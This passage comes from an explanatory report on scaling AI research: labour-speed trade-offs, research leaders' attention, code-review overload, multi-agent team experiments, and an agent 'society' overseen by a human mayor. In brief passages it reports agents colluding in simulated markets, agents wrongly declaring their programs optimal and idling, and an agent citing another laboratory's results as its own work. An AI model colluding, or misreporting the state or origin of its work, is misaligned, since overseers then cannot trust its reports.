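| 2,500 times as many workers at normal speed | 23 times | 354 times |

With λ = 0.4, a fairly harsh penalty, having 50 times as many workers is only as useful as making each worker five times faster. The last two rows have the same total hours of work, but the faster workforce achieves about ten times as much.

In practice, some parts of a project don't speed up. If 10% of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow, doing the rest 50 times faster makes the whole project only 8.5 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland's guess of 20-fold is far below 239-fold, presumably because AutomatedCorp has no more computing power for experiments than NormalCorp.

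The AI workers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that an AI researcher working at human speed needs a fifth of an H100, so AutomatedCorp's workforce takes up a fifth of the company's computing. Doubling the number of copies would cut the computing left for experiments by a quarter and, with λ = 0.4, increase effective labour by only 32%.

One of several objections readers raised to the thought experiment is that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, more than anyone today would know how to use. If AI research had always had so few people and so many chips, researchers would already have automated more of their experiments, and SlowCorp would do much better. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much a lack of labour holds SlowCorp back, and so how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

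Another reader argued that progress depends on the number of experiments with models near the largest size, because some techniques don't work in small models at all, and that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of these experiments. Greenblatt answered that a company could aim for somewhat smaller models and run more experiments at that size. A third reader thought that 1,000 AI research groups might keep rediscovering the same few insights, and considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one. The thought experiment assumes that developers have already solved the problem of repeated discoveries.

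Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who work 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could doubt the benefits of working at human speed for the same reasons that people doubt the benefits of AutomatedCorp. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that returns to labour happen to run out at the human level, but it can't show where they do run out, so the 20-fold figure remains a guess. The difference between number and speed is better supported, because it follows from the reasons that crowding slows research.

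### The leader's time

AutomatedCorp has no human leaders. If people still choose the problems and judge the results, their time becomes scarcer as AI workers multiply. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader has ability C and a fixed amount of attention to divide among projects. Each project produces

E^β × (C × t)^(1−β)

where E is the amount of execution, such as running experiments and writing code, t is the project's share of the leader's attention, and β is between 0 and 1. The leader does best by giving each project attention in proportion to its execution. Adding up the projects then gives

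laboratory output = C^(1−β) × X^β

where X is total execution. With β = 0.6, twice as much execution raises output by 52%, and 1,000 times as much raises it 63-fold. If AI systems could also supply the leader's judgment, C could grow along with X, and doubling both would double output.

Better AI has two opposing effects on the number of people in the laboratory. It makes execution cheaper, so the leader takes on more of it, but it also does tasks that people used to do. The table shows the result if an AI system costs a tenth as much as a person for the same task. All amounts are multiples of their level without AI.

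| Share of tasks done by AI | Total execution | Human members | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 32 |

The number of people rises until AI does about 93% of the tasks, then falls until only the leader is left. If r is the price of AI relative to a person, the turning point is

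s* = (β − r) / (β × (1 − r))

Some tasks, such as handling animals, may always need a person. If such tasks make up more than about 7% of the work, the laboratory never reaches the turning point and keeps its larger staff.

The rise in team size depends on Fourie's assumption that a laboratory spends more whenever the extra output is worth the cost. At the turning point, the laboratory's budget is about 15 times what it was without AI. Most laboratories depend on grants that wouldn't grow like this. With a fixed budget, the number of human members would fall from the start, to 91% of its original level when AI does half the tasks and 53% when it does 90%.

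Fourie found no sign that AI had made research teams larger or smaller by the end of 2025. He followed 2,279 research leaders and their 36,186 preprints, and tested whether the number of authors grew faster in work that AI could more easily take over. The estimated growth was slower in that work, but the difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. He also found no sign of an effect on the number of papers per leader.

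He says this is because researchers began using AI agents only recently. In a survey from early 2026, only 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists regularly used agents that write code, and most of the growth had come since late December 2025. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the data don't yet support or contradict the model.

Fourie forecasts that teams whose work AI could do entirely, such as those in number theory, will peak in size around 2028 or 2029. The date is doubtful because he estimates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the length of software tasks that it completes half the time, and a leader who gets a wrong answer half the time still needs someone to check the work. The forecast also assumes that nearly every researcher eventually adopts AI. If adoption stops between 80% and 100% of the tasks that AI could do, team size peaks in only half of his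 simulations.

### Who checks the extra work?

Checking is already a problem in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. The company measured output by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they are added. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

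He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, using coworkers whose AI use didn't change to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI caused a 46% increase. Developers chose when to adopt it, so the exact figure is uncertain. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the gain is probably larger than a typical company would get.

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI systems reviewed 84%, up from 19%. People left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Because the total tripled, the number with written comments still rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer could apparently give careful attention to about as many changes as before, and the rest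 received a quick approval or no human review.

This did not cause an obvious fall in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

Other companies show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The share of changes reviewed by people was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, even on changes with no trace of AI.

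Much of the extra code never becomes a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. After adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to independent agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (recorded changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

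Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly AI-written code can replace the human work that follows. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code and human work are useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose AI output A and human work H matter equally at one stage of production:

output = (0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The power of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises the stage's output by 21%, and even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. Beyond that, the stage can produce more only if people do more work or AI takes over some of theirs.

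A shortage of users may also contribute. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in most of the large online stores that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not grown. Many of the additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones.

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates for software may not apply elsewhere. A programmer can often test a change within minutes and undo it if it fails. A biologist may need months to find out whether an AI system's hypothesis is right, so checking could limit progress much more in biology than in software. It may be less of a constraint in mathematics, because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language. Fourie notes that an AI system produced such a proof for an open problem in January 2026.

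AI reviewers could relieve the shortage in other fields, but similarity between copies limits how much they help. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both, but if the second is a copy that misses exactly the same errors, 20% still do. A laboratory that uses AI to check AI may therefore need different models, or tests that don't depend on a model's judgment.

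## Do teams of AI agents achieve more as agents are added?

A second AI researcher may add little if it has the same ideas as the first, just as a second AI reviewer adds little if it misses the same errors. The effect of adding researchers is easier to test with AI systems than with people. An experimenter can give the same task to one AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through many steps) and to a team of four copies, then compare the results.

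The published results seem to conflict, largely because experimenters allocate computing power differently. Suppose one agent may use 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Giving four agents 25,000 tokens each keeps total compute fixed, so the experiment tests whether dividing the work helps. If each agent gets 100,000 instead, compute grows with the team, and the experiment tests whether adding capacity helps. The larger team might do twice as much as the single agent, but one agent might have done even more with all 400,000 tokens.

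### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared single agents with teams on a fixed budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from three companies and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A single agent got more rounds of reasoning than each team member, so that the totals were similar.

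The experiments used four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents don't communicate, and the system joins their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team combines a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The table shows how two of these structures changed the success rate.

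| Benchmark | Success rate of one agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

The changes are relative, so the 70% loss in planning is a fall from 57% to 17%. Across all the teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%.

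Financial analysis suits a team because its parts can be done separately. One agent can read company filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. A single agent has to do these jobs one after another and tends to search less widely. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before, such as looking up a recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. Kim and colleagues describe a team that gave the lookup to one agent and asked another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work, and the messages between them took tokens that a single agent could have used for planning.

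Each agent in a team also has only part of the team's information. A single agent can see its whole history, but team members have to compress what they have learned into messages, which loses some of it. When the budget is fixed, each member can also do less reasoning about its own part.

The number of agents had no significant effect of its own, although teams in the main experiment had no more than four. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The gains from adding agents faded sooner for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mixing strong and weak models didn't help much. Centralised teams that mixed them scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the strong model.

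Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts success rates from quantities such as the model's general ability, the number of tools in the task and the amount of communication. It explains 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting. A simpler formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The coordination measures therefore add very little, partly because each measure has only one value per team structure, whatever the task. The full formula is more useful for choosing a team structure. It picked the best one in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 20% by guessing, but those cases came from the same six benchmarks as the data used for fitting.

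Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the table fairly well, since neither kind of team in the table helped on the three benchmarks above that level. However, decentralised teams gained 6% on office tasks, and teams did not always help where a single agent did poorly. The statistical support is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. After they allowed for having only six benchmarks, the tendency for extra agents to help less on easy tasks was no longer significant. The result that remained significant was that tasks easy for one agent are also easier for teams.

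Kim and colleagues may not have kept the budget as fixed as they intended. Centralised teams succeeded almost as often on average as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had fewer than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues say they matched the tokens used for reasoning, which presumably excluded much of the communication between agents. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which makes the lack of an average gain more discouraging.

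### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while centralised teams amplified them 4.4 times because the coordinator caught some mistakes before combining the answers. Decentralised teams amplified errors 7.8 times.

These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computing went into failures. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of the time on average, only about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents. Centralised teams failed 54% of the time, so on average the coordinator brought a team's failure rate back to roughly that of a single agent. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

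The evidence that checking helps is stronger for particular kinds of mistake. Agents working alone left out facts they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Coordination also causes mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred in about 2% of cases in centralised teams and 12% in hybrid teams, where agents had to follow both a coordinator and their colleagues. A laboratory that uses a coordinator should therefore probably keep other communication between agents simple.

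### More agents with more computing

Adding capacity doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of the same model discuss exam questions, and let compute grow with the size of the team. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole conversation so far and added a message. After the third round, the first agent gave the final answer.

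When the models were small, accuracy fell as agents were added, but with larger models it often rose before falling. In one test on abstract algebra, teams of two, four and eight agents answered 61%, 73% and 65% of questions correctly. Li and colleagues attribute the drop between four and eight agents to repetition and conflicting lines of reasoning. Longer text alone doesn't explain it, because they had padded the conversations to the same length with neutral filler.

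The exact peak is unreliable because each subject had only 17 questions. Every team answered each question three times, and the team of four agents got 37 of 51 answers right, while the team of eight got 33. Li and colleagues also limit their rule that accuracy rises and then falls to cases where at least two team sizes matched or beat a single agent, so part of the rise comes from how they chose the cases. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long discussions better.

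Token use grew more predictably, with the square of the number of agents, because each agent adds messages and reads everyone else's. Four agents write 12 messages in three rounds. The second message requires reading one earlier message, the third requires reading two, and so on, for a total of 66 message readings. Eight agents write 24 messages, which require 276 readings, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the reading. A team could avoid much of this by having agents read only short summaries or the messages relevant to their own part.

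Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams, with up to 32 agents building web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. They treat eight as the most efficient size, but total tokens rose throughout the range from one agent to 32. Tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency because it can fall when several agents merely share a job that one could have done. It also doesn't show whether the larger teams built better applications.

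They then designed a team the way Brooks recommended for human programmers, with specialised roles, a coordinator and restrictions on who may communicate. The team's work was about as good as that of existing agent systems and used about as many tokens, but took longer. Restricting communication therefore didn't obviously save tokens or time, perhaps because more of the work had to wait for the coordinator.

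### A fixed number of experiments

Teams of research agents share a budget of experiments as well as tokens. Testing an idea can take far more resources than thinking of it, so an experimenter may limit the number of tests without limiting how much the agents think. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) did this with a system that normally has nine agents. Three analysts propose experiments and the other six agents run them. All nine share a record of successes and failures, comment on one another's proposals, and form new teams when progress stalls.

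One of Gao and colleagues' tasks was to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. The original program scored 0.998. They compared the full system with a single agent and with versions that lacked one of its features.

| Arrangement | Experiments in total | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50 | 0.9790 |
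| Six isolated agents | 50 | 0.9833 |
| Several agents with shared records but no comments | 50 | 0.9814 |
| Several agents in fixed, predefined teams | 71 | 0.9833 |
| Full system | 71 | 0.9777 |

The full system ran more experiments than the isolated agents, but this doesn't explain its better score, because it had reached that score by about experiment 45. Repeating the same arrangement with different random numbers typically changed the score by only about 0.0007, so the 0.0056 gap between the isolated agents and the full system is probably real, even though each arrangement in the table had only one run.

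Dividing 50 experiments among six isolated agents was also worse than giving them all to one agent. Five of the six found the same first improvement within their first two experiments. They halved the amount of text processed in each training step, which allowed about twice as many steps in five minutes. This change brought more than half of the full system's total improvement, but four of the five discoveries were duplicates that added nothing. Gao and colleagues estimate that duplicates took up about a third of the isolated agents' budget. The first improvement can account for at most ten of the 50 experiments, so if the estimate is right, the agents must have repeated each other's later work too.

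After that, some of the agents went in different directions, but they couldn't combine their gains because they worked in isolation. If one agent improves the program's learning schedule and another improves its structure, a third agent needs access to both changes to test them together.

Sharing results wasn't enough to stop the duplication. In the version without comments, agents could still see one another's best programs and failed attempts, but different teams tested the same ranges of settings. Gao and colleagues estimate that this version needed about 1.85 times as many experiments as a comparable run of the full system. A comment on a proposal can stop a duplicate before anyone runs it, when the shared results wouldn't yet show the overlap.

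### Is the team better than one agent?

The comparison with one agent is much closer. The full system beat the single agent by 0.0013 after 50 experiments, but three runs of the full system ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, and the single agent's 0.9790 falls within that range. With 83 experiments, the single agent reached 0.9773. This task is little evidence that nine agents eventually find a better program than one, though they may find a good one after fewer experiments.

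The team did better in a different test, in which Gao and colleagues started both systems from the full system's best program and gave them the same list of failed ideas. The team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the single agent made no progress in 100 experiments. The single agent never proposed the first change that the team found, and mostly adjusted settings that were already close to their best values.

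Their most convincing result comes from predicting how mutations affect the binding of a coronavirus protein to human cells. The team and the single agent started from the same method and ran the same number of experiments. Over three runs each, the team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measurements, compared with 0.809 for the single agent. Both added more sources of evidence in every run. The team also transformed the data each time in a way that the original method didn't, and the single agent never did this.

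The team used more tokens than the single agent in these comparisons. The extra tokens may be worthwhile when experiments are expensive, but the comparisons don't show whether a single agent would have caught up if it had used as many tokens to think before each experiment.

Gao and colleagues also credit the agents' freedom to regroup. When they ran the full system's starting teams without regrouping, the result was 0.9794. That is worse than the full system's best run but slightly better than its worst, so it is uncertain whether regrouping helped on this task.

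### When a larger team learns less

The effect of changing the number of agents varied widely between research tasks. The table shows single runs by Gao and colleagues. The first task is to predict whether a drug will block a channel in heart cells, scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect predictions. The second is a version of the protein task in which agents start without an existing method. The one-agent row comes from a separate single-agent program.

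| Agents | Drug safety (higher is better) | Protein binding (higher is better) | Language model training (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.593 | 0.9790 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.9777 |
| 4 | 0.803 | 0.835 | 0.9778 |
| 9 | 0.867 | 0.670 | 0.9777 |
| 14 | 0.843 | 0.506 | 0.9821 |

In protein binding, two agents did best, and 14 did worse than one. Three runs with nine agents scored between 0.635 and 0.685, so the decline from two agents to 14 is much too large to be ordinary variation between runs. In drug safety, nine agents did best, but repeated runs varied from 0.830 to 0.867, so the difference between nine agents and 14 is unreliable.

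One possible reason for the decline is that a larger team has fewer chances to learn from its own results. In language model training, two agents ran 51 experiments in about 26 rounds, counting a round as each agent acting once, while fourteen agents ran 50 in about four rounds. The larger team therefore started most of its experiments before it could see the results of the others. If progress depends on a chain of small improvements, four rounds may be too few, however many experiments each contains.

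Gao and colleagues suggest using enough agents to keep the available equipment busy, then adding analysts only while they bring new proposals. Repeated ideas and a list of experiments that sit unrun are signs of too many agents. If the list contains only minor variations on one idea, the team may need more analysts.

### Agents that stop exploring

Agents can also get stuck because of what they remember. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four isolated agents and a communicating team of four on four tasks, using the same total number of tokens for each arrangement. Each arrangement ran three times on each task.

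Four isolated agents splitting a fixed budget scored 21% higher on average than one agent with the whole budget on a programming contest problem. They scored 10% and 14% higher on two other tasks, but did no better at training a small language model. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, dividing a fixed budget can help a good deal or not at all.

The 21% gain may come simply from having four chances and keeping the best. The single agent's contest scores averaged 795,000 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 210,000. The best of four such runs would average about 1,010,000 if the scores were normally distributed. The isolated agents, each with a quarter of the budget, averaged 964,000. Their best run was only 5% better than the single agent's best, so parallel work seems to have prevented bad results more than it produced exceptionally good ones.

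All the arrangements slowed down long before they used up their budgets. On the contest problem, agents began by changing around 100 lines of code at a time, but the single agent was soon changing only a few. The team's changes shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and its reasoning before each change fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. In another task, about 70% of the single agent's completed turns produced no new program to test. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents stick more to their earlier attempts as their history grows.

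To fix this, they erased the agents' conversations and all earlier programs except the best one, then let fresh agents continue from that program. A communicating team that did this three times scored 39% higher than the single agent on the contest problem and 14% higher than the isolated agents. It also did best on the other three tasks.

Part of this gain comes from forgetting rather than teamwork. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues let stalled agents make 30 more attempts each, with or without their memories. A single agent improved by 4.5% without its memories and by 1.6% with them. A team of four improved by 9.2% without its memories, but it made four times as many attempts and cost $15.32 instead of $3.44. The test therefore doesn't show that a team would beat a single agent that forgot regularly and had the same budget.

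Before the first forgetting, agents that could read one another's programs were 13% ahead of isolated agents on one task but slightly behind on the contest problem. Sharing a good program lets every agent improve it, but it also draws them all towards the same solution.

### Shared notes and assigned work

Even a clear note may not prevent two agents from doing the same work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of CORAL, an existing system whose agents choose their own experiments and share notes. Two agents started from the same program, added the same feature and got the same score. Both then worked on the same next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it. The other may not have read the note in time, or may have read it and kept to its plan.

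In another CORAL run, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the agents continued until they had used a billion. They repeatedly declared their programs optimal and waited. In 98% of their last 1,500 sessions, they used no tools, so they weren't testing anything. Restarting the agents didn't help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

Zhang and colleagues instead built a system in which an advisor reads a summary of all the results so far and assigns each worker a different experiment. Workers see only their own assignment, program and recent results. The advisor and workers each start a new conversation every time they act, and the surrounding software keeps the complete record.

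They compared this system with CORAL and two others, giving each the same total number of tokens, up to a billion. It had the best final result on every task. On one task, speeding up a small program for a simulated chip, all three of its runs beat all nine runs of the other systems. The advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens, so good coordination need not use many tokens. The evidence for the other tasks is weaker, because each system had only one run on most of them.

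Removing the advisor's assignments led workers to implement the same feature repeatedly. Letting workers see one another's work also hurt performance, though a short experiment could easily miss the loss. On the chip task, it made the final program only 5 to 11 steps slower when Zhang and colleagues continued a run for 100 million tokens, but 224 steps slower over a full run of a billion tokens.

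These results help explain why forgetting worked for Tan and colleagues. They erased both the conversations and the record of earlier attempts, so their experiment can't show which had made the agents stall. Zhang and colleagues discarded only the conversations, and their agents kept making progress with the record, which suggests that a long conversation does more harm than a well-organised record. A laboratory applying this would keep notes on failed experiments but control who reads them and when.

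### Finishing sooner

A team of agents may finish sooner than a single agent even if its answer is no better. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of workers from one to 15 while keeping total tokens fixed, and the time to finish fell by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3. In one case, larger groups of workers were well behind after a quarter of the budget but ended with almost the same result as the smallest group. The best number of workers varied from task to task.

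If 15 workers reach the same result about seven times as fast as one, the pace of work grows roughly as the number of workers to the power of 0.7, since 15^0.7 is about 6.7. This resembles a research elasticity of 0.7, but it applies to one project with a fixed token budget. A field's elasticity also depends on whether its researchers find different things worth knowing, and timing how fast workers reach the same program doesn't test that.

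Adding graphics processors, the chips that run the experiments, brought a smaller gain in the language model task that Gao and colleagues used. With the number of agents unchanged, the average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one processor to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. Four processors were only 2.2 times as fast as one because the agents' reasoning took as long as before.

### What the scores leave out

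Every task in these studies gives agents a clear goal and is scored by a program or answer key. Researchers, however, often have to decide which question is worth asking and what would count as an answer. A coordinator can readily divide a financial report into three parts, but an unsolved scientific problem is hard to divide as neatly before anyone understands it. Teams could therefore do worse in open-ended research than in these tests. They could also do better, because agents may be less likely to start in the same place when a problem has no obvious first step.

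A single score can also miss a decline on other measures. When Gao and colleagues applied their protein method to 217 datasets, it ranked mutations more accurately, but its average squared error rose slightly. The agents had worked only on the ranking, so they had no reason to keep that error down. In the language model task, the agents saw their score on the same test text after every experiment, so some of their later gains may depend on that text.

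Some tests are too easy to show any benefit from a larger team. Zhang and colleagues found that after only 5 million tokens, four systems had almost identical scores on a well-known problem of fitting 26 circles into a square, so more agents could hardly improve the result. A test that stops too early can also favor the wrong system. On four software projects, Zhang and colleagues' own system was behind the best competitor after a quarter of the budget but ahead at the end.

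Scores also don't measure the knowledge that a team produces along the way. In one language model run, the full system tried 75 experiments and rejected 67 of them. It recorded why many of the changes had failed, and those notes could save other researchers from repeating the work.

These experiments also put every agent on the same problem, where crowding is likely to be worst. A laboratory with 100 agents could instead give them 100 unrelated problems. The agents would then have little reason to exchange messages or repeat one another's experiments, and total output might grow almost in proportion to their number until the laboratory ran out of worthwhile problems or people to check the answers.

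## What happens when AI agents are organised into laboratories with funding and review?

A company that runs thousands of AI agents on unrelated problems has to decide which problems get its computing power. Funders and institutions make most of these decisions for human researchers. AI developers could build similar institutions for agents, which would be like founding new laboratories instead of adding workers to old ones.

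*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) compares four ways of organising a large population of research agents that share one supply of computing power, and favours organising them as a society.

| Form | How it works | Fault in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Agents take one project through a fixed series of stages | It covers only one project |
| Planner | A supervising agent decides what every other agent does next | The supervisor would have to know in advance which questions will prove productive |
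| Swarm | Agents share an environment that has no institutions | They duplicate work, crowd into the same directions and may organise themselves in unintended ways |
| Society | Lasting agents work under explicit rules for roles, funding, review and memory | Untested against the others |

The case against planners is less settled than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that an advisor that assigned every experiment did better than agents that chose their own. But its workers were all improving the same program, and a score measured their progress. A planner choosing between a question in chemistry and one in linguistics has no such score.

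*The Station* (2025) offers some support for the worry about swarms. Its agents shared an environment and chose their own work, and some built code for others to use. When the experimenters gave them no research objective, the agents developed a culture and metaphysical beliefs, which could lead to collective delusions.

### From a call to a grant

The society consists of laboratories, each with a short mandate and its own lead agents. Each lead agent keeps its identity, notes and record between projects, and has a role partly drawn from the philosophers' models of divided labour. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend promising results, and sceptics try to replicate or refute others' findings.

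One human, the "mayor", oversees all the laboratories. Grants take the form of credit for computing, because experiments are expensive while proposals and reviews cost little. A project goes through these steps:

1. The mayor issues a call with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and sends it to chosen laboratories.
2. Each lead agent there writes either a proposal, with a method and a budget, or a refusal that argues against doing the work.
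3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the last whether it is a risk worth taking.
4. The proposals with the best scores win grants, as far as the call's budget allows, and any credit left over goes back to the common pool.
5. The lead agent of each funded project directs a group of about 100 agents, which work as a pipeline and produce a report.

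The mayor decides what the calls contain, which laboratories receive them, how the judges work and how much credit exists, but does not assign tasks. When laboratories refuse a call, the mayor learns what they think is wrong with it.

Sceptics compete for grants like everyone else and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. They receive the same grant whether or not the original result holds up. Laboratories present their results at occasional conferences, so they have time to test different approaches before they all see which is ahead. This follows Zollman's argument for slower communication.

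Asaria and colleagues prefer enforced rules to written instructions. They cite an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while instructions not to collude made no reliable difference.

### The first results

Asaria and colleagues have run this design with about ten thousand agents, of which only a few hundred are lead agents. The total includes every agent that has ever done research there, so fewer may have worked at any one time. Over several funding calls, the laboratories submitted about 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. No human had to act between the opening of a call and its first project reports.

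The mayor began by asking for improvements to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, but did not specify a method. The laboratories read the literature and converged on "growth", which means enlarging a small trained model instead of training a large one from scratch.

One of the first laboratories found a small gain from enlarging a small trained model instead of training a large one from scratch, but couldn't say whether to count the computing used to train the small model. Counting it can reverse the result. Suppose training the large model from scratch takes 100 units of computing, while enlarging the small one and training it to the same quality takes 60. Enlarging saves 40% if the small model's training isn't counted. If that training took 20 units and is counted, the saving falls to 20%. If it took 50, enlarging uses 10% more computing than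 training from scratch.

A laboratory not involved in this work then proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and include the computing used for the small model. It reported that the grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17% lower than that of the same model trained from scratch. It estimated that growing a model could reach the same quality with about 30% less computing. Several laboratories tested the claim without exchanging messages and did not all reach the same answer, so the mayor has opened a new call to settle it.

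The 30% figure relies on a curve relating computing to quality for models trained from scratch. The laboratory ran each method three times, and the gap between the methods was nearly 100 times the spread among the runs from scratch. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but every run could share a fault, such as poor settings for training from scratch. The laboratory had also rebuilt the training text, and its baseline differed substantially from the earlier laboratory's.

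Asaria and colleagues suggest that a planner would have had to notice the accounting problem before assigning any work, whereas in the society a laboratory could point it out and win a grant to study it. But the earlier laboratory had already raised the accounting question in its paper, so a planner that read the paper could have assigned the same experiment. The mayor also read the papers and wrote narrower calls in response, so some of the credit may belong to that person.

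The society reported failures as well as successes. One laboratory found that widening a model late in training made it unusable. Asaria and colleagues asked a group for tighter bounds on a famously difficult number in combinatorics, with proofs that people could check by hand. The group found no such proofs and explained where each method had stalled.

None of this shows that a society does better research than a swarm or a planner, because Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared them using equal amounts of computing. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the society's papers. The society's creators also have a commercial interest in its success. According to BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus*, investors fund their company, Transformer Lab, whose Primus software runs the society's projects.

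### Cheap proposals and similar judges

One small call for proposals attracted close to 100. Fewer human scientists apply because proposals take effort to write, but agents can write them easily. Asaria and colleagues are considering an application fee, a limit on proposals from each laboratory, or a quick selection before full review.

Having many proposals to choose from can be useful if they differ. If the judges' errors are as large as the real differences in quality, the top-scoring proposal out of ten is on average 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the top-scoring proposal out of 100 is 1.8 standard deviations better. However, agents that use the same model often have the same idea. Since the judges score each proposal separately, five versions of one good idea could all score highly and be funded.

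The judges may also be too alike. On a 100-point scale, the judges of method and value scored within a point of each other on average, while the judge of boldness scored about 12 points lower. A judge that takes 12 points off every proposal doesn't change their order, so the harshness may do no harm. Shared errors would matter more. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a study in which nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent judges that n judges are worth is

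n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between judges, ρ, is about 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones. Three judges with that correlation are equivalent to 1.6, and adding more judges can never raise the figure above 2.3. All the society's laboratories also apply to the same panel, so there is no other panel to consider an idea that these judges dislike.

Separate laboratories may not be fully independent either. In one project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. If two laboratories agree because one copied the other, their agreement is not additional evidence for the finding.

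### The earlier comparison with 16 agents

Asaria and colleagues point to one earlier experiment that did hold computing constant. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues gave 16 agents data on kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer and a lymphoma, and asked for new and well-supported findings without setting a specific question. All the agents used GPT-4o but had different research styles and areas of expertise.

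In each of 40 rounds, every agent led an investigation, could invite others to help, and wrote a report. Two agents reviewed each report, and another agent compared it with reports on related topics. The best half of the reports entered a shared archive, and agents gained reputation from acceptances and citations. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran independent agents with the same computing budget but no access to the archive or to one another.

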